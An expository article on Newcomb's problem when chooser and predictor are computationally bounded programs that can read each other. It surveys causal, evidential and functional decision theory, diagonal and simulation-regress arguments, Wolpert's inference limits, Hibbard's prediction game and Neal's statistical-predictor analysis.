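# Newcomb's problem when the chooser and the predictor have limited computation and can read each other

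## Newcomb's problem as a meeting of two decision procedures

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory about making a choice that someone else has already forecast. A chooser faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and she keeps what she takes. A predictor has already examined her and forecast her choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. She knows these rules and knows that the predictor is usually right, but not what it forecast.

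The physicist William Newcomb invented the problem. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), it reached the philosopher Robert Nozick through a mutual friend at a cocktail party. Nozick published it in 1969 in "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice", where he remarked that almost everyone finds the right answer obvious, but people divide almost evenly over which answer that is. Professional philosophers were still divided in a 2020 survey cited in the Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem*, with 39.0% taking both boxes and 31.2% taking one.

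Nozick does not explain how his predictor forecasts choices so well, and much of the debate did not need him to. The problem gets harder when the predictor is a procedure that must produce its forecast in finite time, and the chooser is another procedure that may know how the predictor works. A bounded agent, which must decide within fixed limits on computing steps, memory or proof length, can fail to work out things that follow from what it already knows. It then matters which procedure can work out what the other will do, and how soon.

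### The two arguments

The payoffs to the chooser are these:

| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Chooser takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

According to the dominance argument, the chooser should take both boxes. Comparing the two entries in each column shows that taking both pays exactly $1,000 more, whatever the predictor forecast. The predictor has already acted, so nothing the chooser does now can change what is in the opaque box.

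The expected-payoff argument weights each column by its probability given the act. Let R be the predictor's accuracy, and suppose it is the same for people who take one box and people who take two. One-boxing is then worth R × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth (1 − R) × $1,001,000 + R × $1,000, which simplifies to $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000. One-boxing is worth more when (2R − 1) × $1,000,000 exceeds $1,000, that is, when R is above 0.5005. At an accuracy of 0.9, the example used in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026), one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000.

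Taking one box has the higher expected payoff once the predictor's accuracy exceeds 0.5005. The threshold is this low because the large prize is a thousand times the small one; with a ratio of ten, it would be 0.55. Nozick presumed that everybody would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6. Neal thinks Nozick was wrong about what people would do, and it is hard to see why anyone persuaded by the expected-payoff argument at 0.9 should abandon it at 0.6, where taking one box is worth $600,000 on average and taking both is worth $401,000.

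R describes the predictor's record over many choosers, but the calculation needs this chooser's own probability that the predictor got her right. Neal therefore makes it a condition of the problem that, given the chooser's act, nothing she knows about herself, the method of prediction, or how her deliberation is going should move that probability away from R. This condition is demanding, and a chooser with enough computing power can violate it.

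### Causal, evidential and policy-choosing theories

Causal decision theory (CDT) generalizes the dominance argument into a rule that ranks acts by what they cause. Suppose the chooser thinks the opaque box is full with probability p. Her act has no effect on the contents, so she uses the same p for both acts. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever the value of p. Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, describes the rule as an operation on a causal network, a diagram with arrows running from causes to effects. An agent following CDT cuts every arrow that leads into her own decision before she computes what to expect from each act, which removes any correlation between the decision and the forecast that came from a common cause.

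Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by their expected payoff given that the agent chooses them. In Altair's terms, it leaves the network as it is and conditions on the act. One-boxing is evidence that the opaque box is full, so an EDT agent takes one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 0.5005. The usual objection is that the agent treats every correlation this way. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. A standard EDT agent gives up smoking, which she enjoys, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, even though her choice can't affect whether she has it. Agents that follow refined versions of EDT do smoke, but they also take both boxes.

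In policy-choosing theories, such as updateless and functional decision theory, the agent selects the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare the chooser and the predictor's model of her to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer to the same sum although neither affects the other. An agent who reasons this way does not consider a world in which she takes both boxes while an accurate model of her takes one, so she one-boxes. She also smokes in the lesion problem, because a lesion contains no model of her reasoning. Altair, writing about an earlier theory of this family, adds a node to the network for the output of the agent's algorithm and draws arrows from it to every place where that algorithm runs. The node represents the agent's uncertainty about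 what the algorithm will output. Classical decision theory cannot represent this uncertainty because it assumes that agents know all the logical consequences of their beliefs.

Functional decision theory is less well founded than the calculator analogy suggests. If an agent who follows the theory ends up one-boxing, then to evaluate two-boxing she must suppose that a mathematical function gives an output it does not in fact give. Schwarz points out in *On Functional Decision Theory* that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so the supposition needs special rules. Yudkowsky and Soares have not supplied these rules, and they list this as an open problem.

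### Choosing an act and choosing a program

People arguing about Newcomb's problem often conflate two questions: which act is best once the predictor has filled the boxes, and which decision program it would be best to be, or to submit, before the predictor makes its forecast.

A CDT agent can prefer to commit to one-boxing before the forecast and still prefer to take both boxes after it. Suppose that, before the forecast, someone offers her a device that will force her to take only one box. Yudkowsky and Soares note that she would eagerly accept, because accepting helps to cause a forecast of one-boxing. If the predictor is 90% accurate for people with and without the device, she expects $900,000 with it and $101,000 without it, so by CDT she should be willing to pay up to $799,000 for it. Now suppose the predictor has filled the boxes and left, and someone offers to unlock the device. Unlocking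 it gains her $1,000 whatever the opaque box contains, so she would pay any sum below $1,000 to unlock it. Her choices are consistent, because the forecast she could influence by accepting the device has already been made when she pays to unlock it.

The best-known argument over the problem depends on this gap. One-boxers taunt two-boxers by asking why they are not rich if they are so clever. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), the philosopher David Lewis, himself a two-boxer, replied that he never had a choice about whether to have a million, and that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He called the dispute a standoff and did not expect his reply to convert anybody. A one-boxer thinks a choice is rational because it predictably goes with riches, so she cannot accept that the irrational choice is the one that predictably makes people rich.

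Yudkowsky and Soares try to settle the dispute by asking what the predictor rewards. They grant that it would be unfair to reward agents for how they reach their decisions, as a predictor would if it paid only people who pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet. But they argue that Newcomb's predictor pays according to the act it forecasts, which any agent can perform. Schwarz replies that who does better depends on which people are compared. In his version, both boxes are transparent, and someone who sees a million in the right-hand box gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes or $1,000,000 by leaving the thousand. Two-boxers therefore do better among people who face the same full boxes, but when people are grouped by disposition, those who would leave the thousand do far better, because hardly anyone else ever sees the million.

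Schwarz describes the comparison of dispositions as an engineer's question about which rule to build into an agent so that it scores well over its lifetime. For Newcomb's problem, both camps can accept the answer that the engineer should build a one-boxer, and the wealth of one-boxers is good evidence for it. But that wealth settles which act is best at the moment of choice only for someone who already holds that the best act must be the one the best program would output. Policy-choosing theorists accept this premise, but causal theorists reject it. The engineer's answer also depends on the setting. Schwarz observes that if somebody were set on punishing users of functional decision theory, a sensible engineer would install a different rule.

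When the chooser is a program, the practical question is often which program to write, since somebody writes it before the predictor examines it. But the question of which act to choose remains, because the program needs some rule for what to do in front of the boxes. A program that applies CDT at that point takes both boxes, even if its author wanted the predictor to expect it to take only one.

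### The prisoner's dilemma as two Newcomb problems

In the standard problem, only one party has a decision to make. Lewis argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that this asymmetry is inessential. In his version, two people in separate rooms can each take or decline $1,000, and each also receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other declines.

| | Second prisoner declines | Second prisoner takes $1,000 |
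|---|---|---|
| First prisoner declines | $1,000,000 each | First gets $0, second gets $1,001,000 |
| First prisoner takes $1,000 | First gets $1,001,000, second gets $0 | $1,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which declining the thousand is cooperating and taking it is defecting. Each prisoner gets $1,000 more by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect, each misses out on $1,000,000.

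In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each prisoner can take a thousand dollars. She may also get a million, but her choice has no effect on whether she does. She gets it if and only if the other prisoner declines the thousand. Newcomb's problem is the same, except that the million depends on a prediction that she will decline. Lewis removes this difference by weakening the requirements on a prediction. It need not come before the choice, as long as the choice has no effect on it. Nobody even has to make a prediction if the million depends on some process whose outcome could have served as one. The ideal process would be to put a replica of the chooser in a replica of her situation and see what it does. The replica can be a poor one, since the required reliability, averaged over the two acts, is again only 0.5005. Another person in the same position may well be good enough. Each prisoner therefore faces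 a Newcomb problem in which her partner acts as the predictor.

Lewis concluded that it is rational to defect however alike the two prisoners are, for the same reason that he took both boxes. Someone who one-boxes can use the same parallel to justify cooperating. Yudkowsky and Soares do this for perfect psychological twins, each of whom reasons that her twin will reach the same conclusion she does.

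Under EDT, a very slight resemblance between the two players is enough to justify cooperating. Neal calculates how much is needed for two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, using the payoffs in the table. Suppose Alice's probability that Sue cooperates is p + δ if Alice herself cooperates and p − δ if she defects. Cooperating is then better by 2δ × $1,000,000 − $1,000, which is positive when δ exceeds 0.0005. Suppose also that Alice regards herself and Sue as two draws from one population of embezzlers, and that the cases she has observed are split equally between cooperators and defectors. Under EDT, she should cooperate unless she has observed about a thousand cases, because with fewer, her own decision still shifts her estimate of how often embezzlers cooperate by enough to make cooperating the better choice.

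But Neal does not accept that the prisoner's dilemma is the same as Newcomb's problem. Newcomb's predictor examines the chooser and forecasts what she in particular will do. The prisoner's dilemma has no such individual prediction. If Mary is another embezzler of the same type, Sue's choice predicts what Mary would do exactly as well as it predicts what Alice will do. Neal thinks the dilemma is closer to a problem in which the money depends on how most of a population chooses. He also notes that Lewis's averaging can hide odd cases. Suppose Sue cooperates with probability 0.2 if Alice cooperates, and defects with probability 0.9 if Alice defects. The average reliability is 0.55, well above the threshold, yet Alice would be cooperating while believing that she will probably get nothing.

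This is a good objection to treating two strangers as a full Newcomb problem. It is much weaker when the partner is a close copy of the agent, a case Lewis allows for, or has read her program. Such a partner's choice can track features of her choice that a third party's would lack. EDT and CDT disagree about both strangers and copies, as Neal accepts, so Lewis's result still holds in the form that matters most for programs, which is that an agent can serve as a predictor while making her own choice.

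### What changes when both parties are bounded programs

Neither of the classic arguments requires specifying how much the chooser and the predictor can compute. When both are programs, the problem is underspecified until we fix each one's computation limit, what each can read of the other, which finishes computing first, and whether the predictor has goals of its own.

Neal gives his human choosers ample time, with pencil and paper, after the predictor has filled the boxes. If the chooser is instead a program that runs for a million steps before it answers, and the predictor can run for only a thousand, the predictor can't simulate the chooser to the end. It has to rely on something coarser, such as statistics about similar programs or a proof about their general behaviour, so its forecast will reflect some features of the chooser and miss others. If the budgets were reversed, the predictor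 could run a deterministic chooser on the same inputs and see its answer.

Each side's ability to read the other matters just as much. A predictor with source-code access can read the chooser's full decision procedure, so it can make the kind of individual forecast that, according to Neal, prisoners lack about each other. In the standard problem, the chooser knows the predictor's accuracy and perhaps something about its method, but never the forecast. If she has the predictor's code, the data it used and enough time, she can compute the forecast herself. The opaque box is then effectively transparent. Her probability that it is full is close to 0 or 1 before she chooses, so EDT can no longer take the probability it needs from the predictor's 90% record.

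The order of computation can differ from the order of events. As Lewis pointed out, the standard problem is the same whether the forecast comes before or after the choice, provided the choice does not affect the forecast. But a predictor might fill the box on Monday by calculating what the chooser will do on Friday, while the chooser decides on Friday by calculating what the predictor did on Monday. If each waits for the other's result, neither finishes. One of them has to stop early and settle for an answer reached some other way, which the other can then treat as fixed.

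The standard predictor has no goals that bear on the outcome. It applies a rule, and *Newcomb's problem* gives the predictor's lack of preferences as one reason the problem is not a game in the technical sense. Lewis's prisoners do have preferences, and a predictor program may have them too. If the program stands to gain or lose by what the chooser does, its author will pick its forecasting method with the chooser's likely response in mind. The best program to submit then depends on what the other side submits. When each program can read the other, the matching solution concept is program equilibrium, a set of programs from which no player gains by switching.

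## Why two agents cannot both fully predict each other

If a chooser can compute the predictor's forecast before she acts, she can make it wrong by choosing the other option, however good the predictor's data is. The predictor can prevent this by computing for longer than she does, but then she can't compute its forecast. So at most one of the two can fully simulate the other, though both may still predict each other less exactly.

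### The diagonal argument

Suppose someone claims to have written a perfect forecasting program. Given the full code of any chooser and a description of her situation, it finishes in finite time and correctly outputs "one box" or "two boxes". These steps build a chooser it gets wrong:

1. Write a chooser program, Contrary, that contains a copy of the forecasting program and has access to its own code.
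2. When Contrary faces the boxes, it runs the forecasting program on its own code and waits for the answer.
3. If the answer is "one box", Contrary takes both boxes. If the answer is "two boxes", it takes only the opaque box.
4. The forecast about Contrary is therefore wrong whenever there is one. If the forecasting program never answers, it does not finish in finite time, as its author claimed it would.

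This is a diagonal argument, a form of proof that goes back to Georg Cantor. *Uncomputability and free will* (2012) applies it to an agent who makes predictions about herself false, and compares the argument to the halting problem, the task of deciding for every program whether it ever stops. Alan Turing showed that no program can do this.

For each forecasting program, the diagonal argument produces a chooser that the program gets wrong. That program may still be right about everyone else, and a different program may be right about Contrary, because Contrary reacts only to the forecast it computes. Contrary's motive is also odd for someone in Newcomb's problem, since if the forecast is two-boxing, the opaque box is empty and Contrary gives up the visible $1,000 just to make the predictor wrong. A chooser who only wants money, applies CDT and has computed the forecast takes both boxes whatever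 the forecast was, so she is easy to predict. The argument rules out a predictor that is right about every possible chooser, but it doesn't show that ordinary choosers are hard to predict.

### Scriven, and the reply by Lewis and Richardson

The philosopher Michael Scriven thought the same reasoning made some human behaviour unpredictable in principle. *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965) begins with forecasts that defeat themselves. For example, an insurer who refuses to cover a bad driver shows that he expects another accident, and the driver may then take more care. Scriven argued that keeping the forecast secret doesn't help if the subject can work it out for herself.

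In Scriven's argument, a predictor infers a rational chooser's decision from a body of information. The chooser cares more about falsifying any forecast of her choice than about which option she ends up with. She knows what information the predictor has and can work out what it implies before she must act. If it implies that she will take one box, she works this out and takes both. The information has then implied something false, so some of it must have been false. True information therefore cannot imply any forecast of her choice. Scriven thought this was worse for the predictor than having to hide its forecast, because a hidden forecast can still be made.

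Scriven used an experiment on himself to answer the objection that a person would have to do what we predicted if we knew everything about her. Someone guesses aloud whether he will turn his head left or right, and he does the opposite. An omniscient psychologist might have made the other forecast, the one he could not have defied, but each guess has an even chance of matching the psychologist's forecast. Over ten rounds, the chance that he never defies a forecast the psychologist would have made is below one in a thousand. The predictor also can't succeed by working out its forecast and then reversing it, because the chooser duplicates the whole calculation, including any reversals, and defies the final forecast.

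David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that the predictor's failure means little unless it had enough time to finish its calculation. The chooser also needs enough time, or she never learns the forecast. But the amount of calculation each needs depends on how much the other does. Scriven had assumed, without saying so, that some pair of amounts would let both finish, an assumption Lewis and Richardson called the Compatibility Premise.

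Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to accept Scriven's hidden premise that the predictor and the chooser can both finish their calculations. If a predictor with perfect data and perfect reliability finishes, its forecast should be true, but if the chooser also finishes, she makes it false. They concluded that Scriven's own argument refuted the premise, so at least one side always fails to finish. If only the predictor finishes, the chooser has no forecast to defy and the predictor is right. If only the chooser finishes, the predictor has to guess, and a chooser who can duplicate the guess will defy it. If neither finishes, both have to guess, and the predictor may be right by luck.

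The premise is easy to accept by accident because "both can in principle do enough calculation" has two meanings. It can mean that for any chooser, some predictor has enough computing power to forecast it, and that for any predictor, some chooser has enough to evade it. Lewis and Richardson accepted both claims. It can also mean that, within a single pair, the predictor has enough computing power to forecast the chooser and the chooser has enough to evade the predictor, which is what Scriven needed.

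Scriven might instead have supposed a chooser with no limits, who waits until she has either duplicated the forecast or found that the predictor can't finish. Lewis and Richardson replied that if a chooser can be unlimited, so can a predictor. If either finished, the other could finish too, and the Compatibility Premise would be true. So if the premise is false, both calculate forever, which Lewis and Richardson denied is possible even in principle.

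Scriven's result holds if, as he assumed, the chooser has time to derive everything the predictor could derive. But Lewis and Richardson showed that this assumption itself gives the chooser the advantage, and that a predictor with enough computation could regain it. Scriven's argument therefore does not show that any chooser is unpredictable to every possible predictor.

### Step budgets and the regress of simulation

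For programs that predict by simulation, the failure of the Compatibility Premise is a matter of arithmetic. Let the predictor run for *P* steps and the chooser for *C* steps. Suppose that simulating a program to the end costs at least as many steps as the program itself takes, plus an overhead *k* greater than zero for setting up the simulation and using the result. For each to simulate the other, we need

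*P* ≥ *C* + *k* and *C* ≥ *P* + *k*.

Substituting the second inequality into the first gives *P* ≥ *P* + 2*k*, which is impossible because each side would have to run longer than the other.

Take an overhead of 10 steps and suppose that each program uses its whole budget:

| Predictor's steps | Chooser's steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | The predictor needs 910 steps and obtains the choice; the chooser would need 1,010 |
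| 1,000 | 1,005 | The predictor needs 1,015 and the chooser 1,010, so neither finishes |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | The chooser needs 1,010 steps and obtains the forecast; the predictor would need 1,110 |

Aaronson (2013) concludes in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* that computational limits can't prevent Alice from predicting Bob, since she needs only slightly more computing power than he has. He notes that a single program can simulate any program that runs for *n*² steps, using about *n* to the power 2.0001 steps. The time hierarchy theorem, a standard result on what programs can compute with more running time, rules out only a general simulator that is significantly faster than the programs it simulates.

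Without a computation budget, two programs that simulate each other never finish. Suppose the predictor's first instruction is to run the chooser, and the chooser's first instruction is to run the predictor. The predictor starts a simulated chooser, which starts a simulated predictor, and so on, so no copy ever reaches its second instruction. This happens even if the chooser intends to do exactly what the predictor forecasts. Either forecast would then be correct, but the simulation would never return one.

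A crude stopping rule makes the programs halt but doesn't make the forecast reliable. Suppose the innermost predictor stops simulating and outputs "one box", and the chooser is contrary, meaning she does the opposite of whatever forecast she reads. The simulated chooser who reads this output takes both boxes, the predictor simulating her forecasts two-boxing, and the next simulated chooser takes one box. The answer flips at every simulated chooser, so the outermost forecast depends on whether their number is odd or even. If the actual chooser has time to run the outermost predictor, she does the opposite of its forecast too. Programs can avoid this by proving facts about each other or by stopping the chain at random.

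### Wolpert's limits on mutual inference

David Wolpert proved a version of the limit that does not depend on running time. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) defines an "inference device", which covers anything that observes, predicts or remembers. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) gives the theorems in a simpler form. A device has a setup, which includes the question it must answer, and a yes-or-no conclusion. It infers a quantity if, for each value the quantity might have, some setup guarantees a correct conclusion about whether the quantity has that value.

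No device can infer everything, since none can correctly answer whether its own answer will be "no". Wolpert's second theorem is that two separate devices cannot infer each other, where "separate" means that no setup of one rules out any setup of the other. In his example, someone asks Bob whether Alice is thinking "yes", and asks Alice whether Bob is *not* thinking "yes". One of them must be wrong. If Bob correctly answers yes, Alice is thinking "yes", and she is wrong because Bob is thinking "yes" too. If Bob correctly answers no, Alice is thinking "no", and she is wrong because Bob is not thinking "yes".

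The theorem holds however much computing power the devices have, even if they can compute things no ordinary computer can, and even if they are allowed to answer after the event. The limit applies because both devices are part of the world they answer questions about. In their work on the paradox of predictability, the philosophers Rummens and Cuypers likewise distinguish prediction by a system embedded in the universe from prediction by an observer outside it. Newcomb's predictor is embedded, because it puts money in a box or leaves the box empty.

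But the theorem only rules out guaranteed mutual inference. If errors are allowed, Wolpert can construct two separate devices that each infer the other with accuracy as close to perfect as we like. Nearly all the probability in his construction falls on cases in which both devices have the same setup and give the same answer, so questions that force a contradiction rarely come up.

A stricter limit applies again if the setups are statistically independent. Wolpert scores a device on each question from 0 for coin-flipping to 1 for perfect accuracy, using the best setup for that question, and then averages the scores. For two devices with two equally likely setups each, the product of their average scores is at most 1/4. Both can average 1/2, for example, if each answers one question perfectly and guesses at the other, which makes it right 75% of the time on average. In Newcomb's problem, the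 expected-payoff argument needs an accuracy of only a little over 50%, so a limit like this would still allow more than enough accuracy.

### What the argument leaves open

The step-budget inequality applies to a predictor that has to run the chooser, but a predictor can sometimes prove what a program will do without running it. If a chooser counts to a million and then always takes one box, anyone who reads her code can tell what she will do long before she finishes. The time hierarchy theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns methods that must work on every program of a given running time. The predictor may also rely on an abstract description of the chooser. If it knows that she follows CDT and that she believes her act can't affect the boxes, it can predict two-boxing without knowing how many steps she will spend thinking.

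A predictor can also use statistics instead of simulating the chooser. Aaronson once wrote a program that asked people to press the G and H keys freely and predicted the next key from patterns in their earlier presses. It was regularly right about 70% of the time. He also describes a brain-scanning study in which Soon and colleagues predicted which of two buttons a person would press, at least four seconds ahead and with about 60% accuracy. Either accuracy would give one-boxing the higher expected payoff in Newcomb's problem, though pressing keys is very different from deliberating over a million dollars. Neal thinks that a predictor could use statistical patterns to predict people with useful accuracy, and would need to simulate their thoughts only for near-perfect prediction.

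A predictor can also keep its forecast from the chooser. Aaronson suggests putting it in a sealed envelope or using a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the forecast in encrypted form so that the predictor can reveal it later. Either would show afterwards that the predictor knew what the chooser would do. But Scriven's point was that a chooser may be able to recompute the forecast, and neither method prevents that. The predictor therefore needs more computing power than the chooser or data the chooser lacks. Scriven allowed for secret data, but advised the predictor not to act on a good forecast until there is a lot to gain, because doing so tends to reveal the data behind it. A predictor who meets each chooser only once has less reason to wait.

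### When both boxes are transparent

In Schwarz's version of the problem, both boxes are transparent, so the chooser can see whether the million is there and doesn't need to compute the forecast. Her policy must specify a response to a full box and a response to an empty one, which gives four policies instead of two, as *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* sets out. Suppose first that the predictor keeps the usual rule and fills the right-hand box if and only if it forecasts one-boxing.

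| If she sees the million | If she sees an empty box | Forecasts that come true | Payoff under the usual rule | Payoff under the repaired rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one | Takes one | One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Takes both | Takes both | Two-boxing | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Takes one | Takes both | Either | $1,000,000 or $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Takes both | Takes one | Neither | $1,001,000 or $0 | $0 |

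For the first two policies, the payoffs under the usual rule depend on the predictor forecasting correctly. The last policy is Contrary again, this time needing no computing power. The predictor is wrong about Contrary whatever it does with the box, so we cannot consistently assume that the predictor is accurate about every possible chooser.

Under the third policy, the chooser makes every forecast come true. If the predictor fills the box, she leaves the $1,000, and if it leaves the box empty, she takes both. The predictor therefore decides what she does, so its perfect record is no evidence of skill. It could save money by leaving the box empty every time. It would always be right about this chooser, and she would get $1,000 each time instead of $1,000,000.

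*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) avoids this problem by changing the predictor's rule. The predictor fills the box if and only if it forecasts that the chooser would take only that box on seeing it full. Her policy fixes how she responds to a full box, so a correct forecast exists for all four policies, and nothing she does can make it false. Under this rule, Contrary finds the box empty, takes only that box and leaves with nothing. However, nobody can check the forecast directly when the box is empty, because the chooser never faces the full box that the forecast was about.

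Public election forecasts raise the same difficulty. Herbert Simon showed that a pollster can sometimes publish a correct forecast by allowing in advance for how voters will react to it. Scriven answered that this can fail if the reaction jumps at the point where the forecast winner changes. Suppose 55% would vote for a candidate without a forecast, but 10% of the electorate will desert her if she is forecast to win. If the pollster forecasts a win, she gets 45% and loses, and if he forecasts a loss, she gets 55% and wins, so no published forecast is right. If only 3% deserted, a forecast of 52% would be correct. The contrary chooser's response also jumps, because she has only two acts available. When forecasting either act would make her choose the other, a forecast that she will choose between them at random, with particular probabilities, is sometimes correct.

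### Hibbard's prediction game

For Lewis and Richardson, the outcome depended on which side could do enough calculation. Bill Hibbard's *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* turns that contest into a repeated game. In each round, an evader and a predictor each output 0 or 1 after seeing the other's outputs from all earlier rounds. The predictor wins if the two outputs match, and the evader wins if they differ. Neither sees the other's current output, so each has to predict it.

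Hibbard proved that for any computable limit on running time, there is a predictor that eventually stops making mistakes against every evader that keeps within the limit. In round *n*, this predictor lists all evader programs up to length *n* and runs each one for as long as the limit allows. It throws out any program whose outputs don't match the evader's past moves, and uses the next move of the first remaining program as its prediction. Once the evader's own program is on the list and running within the limit, it is never thrown out, and each program ahead of it can cause at most one more mistake before the predictor throws that program out.

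If we swap the roles and flip the outputs, the same proof gives an evader that eventually escapes every predictor within the limit. The two results don't conflict, because each winner runs for longer than the opponents it is sure to beat. They are formal versions of the two harmless claims that Lewis and Richardson accepted. A player who chooses truly at random wins half the rounds against anyone, but one who uses a pseudo-random algorithm loses to an opponent with enough extra computing power.

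The winning programs are far too slow to be practical. If the limit on steps doubles each round, after round 400 it exceeds a published estimate of all the operations the universe has ever performed. Hibbard therefore also tried small programs that learn their opponent's behavior from lookup tables, with table size representing computing power. A player's table grew with each win and shrank with each loss. Over a broad range of settings, one player ended up with all the resources and kept them. Hibbard (2014) printed the code in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. In it, a player makes a random move about once every hundred rounds. He notes in the code's comments that more frequent random moves let the loser come back, and that one-sided outcomes become impossible if the total resources grow fast enough.

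The experiments support the claim that more computing power wins less strongly than the theorem does. Under their rules, whoever is ahead gets extra resources, which causes some of the instability. But the theorem shows that in a game of pure opposition, a large enough advantage in computing power always benefits the agent that has it. Newcomb's problem is different because the chooser wants the predictor to forecast one-boxing. If she uses extra computing power to work out the forecast and then takes both boxes whatever it was, a predictor that knows this about her will leave the opaque box empty.

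## How the prediction is made, and when taking both boxes is reasonable

A predictor can forecast well without having more computing power than the chooser. It can use statistics about people who resemble her, or, if it has enough computing power, it can run a copy of her and see what the copy does. Either method could be accurate enough for the expected-payoff argument, but the thinking she does in front of the boxes has a bearing on the forecast only if the predictor simulates her. A predictor that uses statistics puts her in a category before she starts thinking and looks up what other people in that category chose. In a simulation, the copy has already gone through her reasoning, and the predictor fills the box according to what the copy chose.

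Neal, a statistician, argues that CDT gives the right answer in both cases. He thinks she should take both boxes if the predictor uses statistics, and one box if it simulates her.

### What the chooser must not know

Neal requires that nothing the chooser knows should change her probability that the forecast is correct. If C is the event that it is correct, B is everything she knows and R is the predictor's accuracy, this means that

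Pr(C | she takes one box, B) = Pr(C | she takes both, B) = R.

A predictor can have an excellent record and still fail this condition for a particular person. Neal's example comes from a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019) about a game show whose oracle, Cassandra, is right 99% of the time. A working parent takes one box and wins $1,000,000. The next contestant is a graduate student in philosophy, and Cassandra asked her only whether she was one. Her classmates scoff at the parent's choice. She takes both boxes, finds the opaque one empty and leaves with $1,000.

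Neal points out that the student in the story could have worked out that her box was empty. She knows that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes, and that Cassandra knows nothing else about her. Cassandra has therefore almost certainly predicted that she will take both, whatever she actually does. One-boxing would get her nothing, so EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes, even though the story seems to mock people who do.

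Yudkowsky and Soares, whose theory has agents choose policies, would take one box even when both boxes are transparent, because the predictor has modelled the chooser's response. Cassandra has not modelled this student, so by their reasoning too the student should take both boxes, unless her fellow students reason so much like her that Cassandra's statistics are in effect a record of her own decision procedure.

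Neal tries to fix the story by making the student a former military intelligence officer who has just started her course and doesn't know what philosophers choose. If she considers herself a typical student, her choice is now evidence about what the others do, and so about the forecast. But if she thinks her background makes her unusual, the condition fails again, because Cassandra could be right about 99% of philosophy students without any skill at predicting former officers.

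### Forecasting from categories

Neal wants a predictor that somebody could build today. It might sort people by whether they were born in North America, whether they have taken a philosophy course, their height and their brain volume. Splitting people into two groups on each trait gives 16 categories. The predictor then needs data on how often people in each category take one box.

A predictor that forecasts the majority choice in each category is usually more accurate for one kind of chooser than the other. Suppose 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. The predictor is then right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. It can equalize these rates at 77% by forecasting one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 14% of the larger one.

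Collecting the statistics requires some dishonesty. People's answers to a hypothetical question may not match what they would do with real money, so the predictor has to put a sample of people in fake Newcomb problems and convince them that it already has a good record. Because their choices may depend on the accuracy it claims, it has to keep adjusting the claim until it matches the accuracy it can achieve with people who believe it.

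The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky ran something close to one of these fake problems in 1992. They asked 40 people several dozen questions about prisoner's dilemmas, then falsely told them that a program had analysed their answers and predicted their choice in a Newcomb problem. 65% took one box, though the stakes were only around a dollar. Shafir and Tversky found a simple rule that would have correctly predicted about 70% of the one-boxers and about 70% of the two-boxers. The rule would probably do worse on other people, since they chose it using the same 40. Even so, statistical prediction could very likely beat the 0.5005 accuracy that EDT requires for taking one box.

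It is harder to ensure that the chooser can't see through the forecast. If she knows her category and how often the predictor forecasts one-boxing for it, her probability that the box is full equals that frequency, whatever she chooses. If she doesn't know her category, perhaps because it depends on her genes, Neal's condition holds exactly, even if she has seen all the predictor's statistics. Her choice is then a clue to which category she is in.

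Real choosers fall somewhere in between, because they know a great deal about themselves that the predictor doesn't. In one of Neal's calculations, the predictor's accuracy is 0.7, but it ignores a trait that the chooser shares with only a fifth of people. Her probability that it is right about her drops to about 0.56, whichever act she chooses. This violates Neal's condition, but EDT still recommends one box. His condition is stricter than it needs to be just to make EDT and CDT disagree. They disagree whenever her choice has no effect on the box's contents but her probability that it is full is more than 0.001 higher if she takes one box than if she takes both.

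### Neal's case for taking both boxes

Almost everyone agrees that the chooser in the smoking lesion problem should smoke. Neal tries to extend this judgement to Newcomb's problem in steps.

In the usual version, the lesion causes a desire to smoke. Defenders of EDT say that the smoker notices this desire and can already infer from it that she probably has the lesion, so smoking gives her no further evidence of it. This is known as the tickle defence. Neal changes the story so that everybody wants to smoke and knows the facts. The lesion now works by inclining people towards a decision rule, such as CDT, that recommends smoking. Her desire is therefore no longer evidence of the lesion, and her decision is the first sign of it. Neal thinks she should still smoke. This version is closer to Newcomb's problem, where everyone wants the money and knows the rules, so people who choose differently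 must be reasoning differently.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, thinks a lesion like this is absurd, because a realistic one would also cause smoking among people who had never heard of the correlation. EDT and CDT give those people the same advice, so the lesion could not be working through their choice between the two rules. Neal replies that we can suppose everyone has heard of the correlation. The story is then far-fetched but coherent, and EDT seems to recommend not smoking. Policy-choosing theorists can agree with Neal that the chooser should smoke, because this lesion doesn't model her reasoning either.

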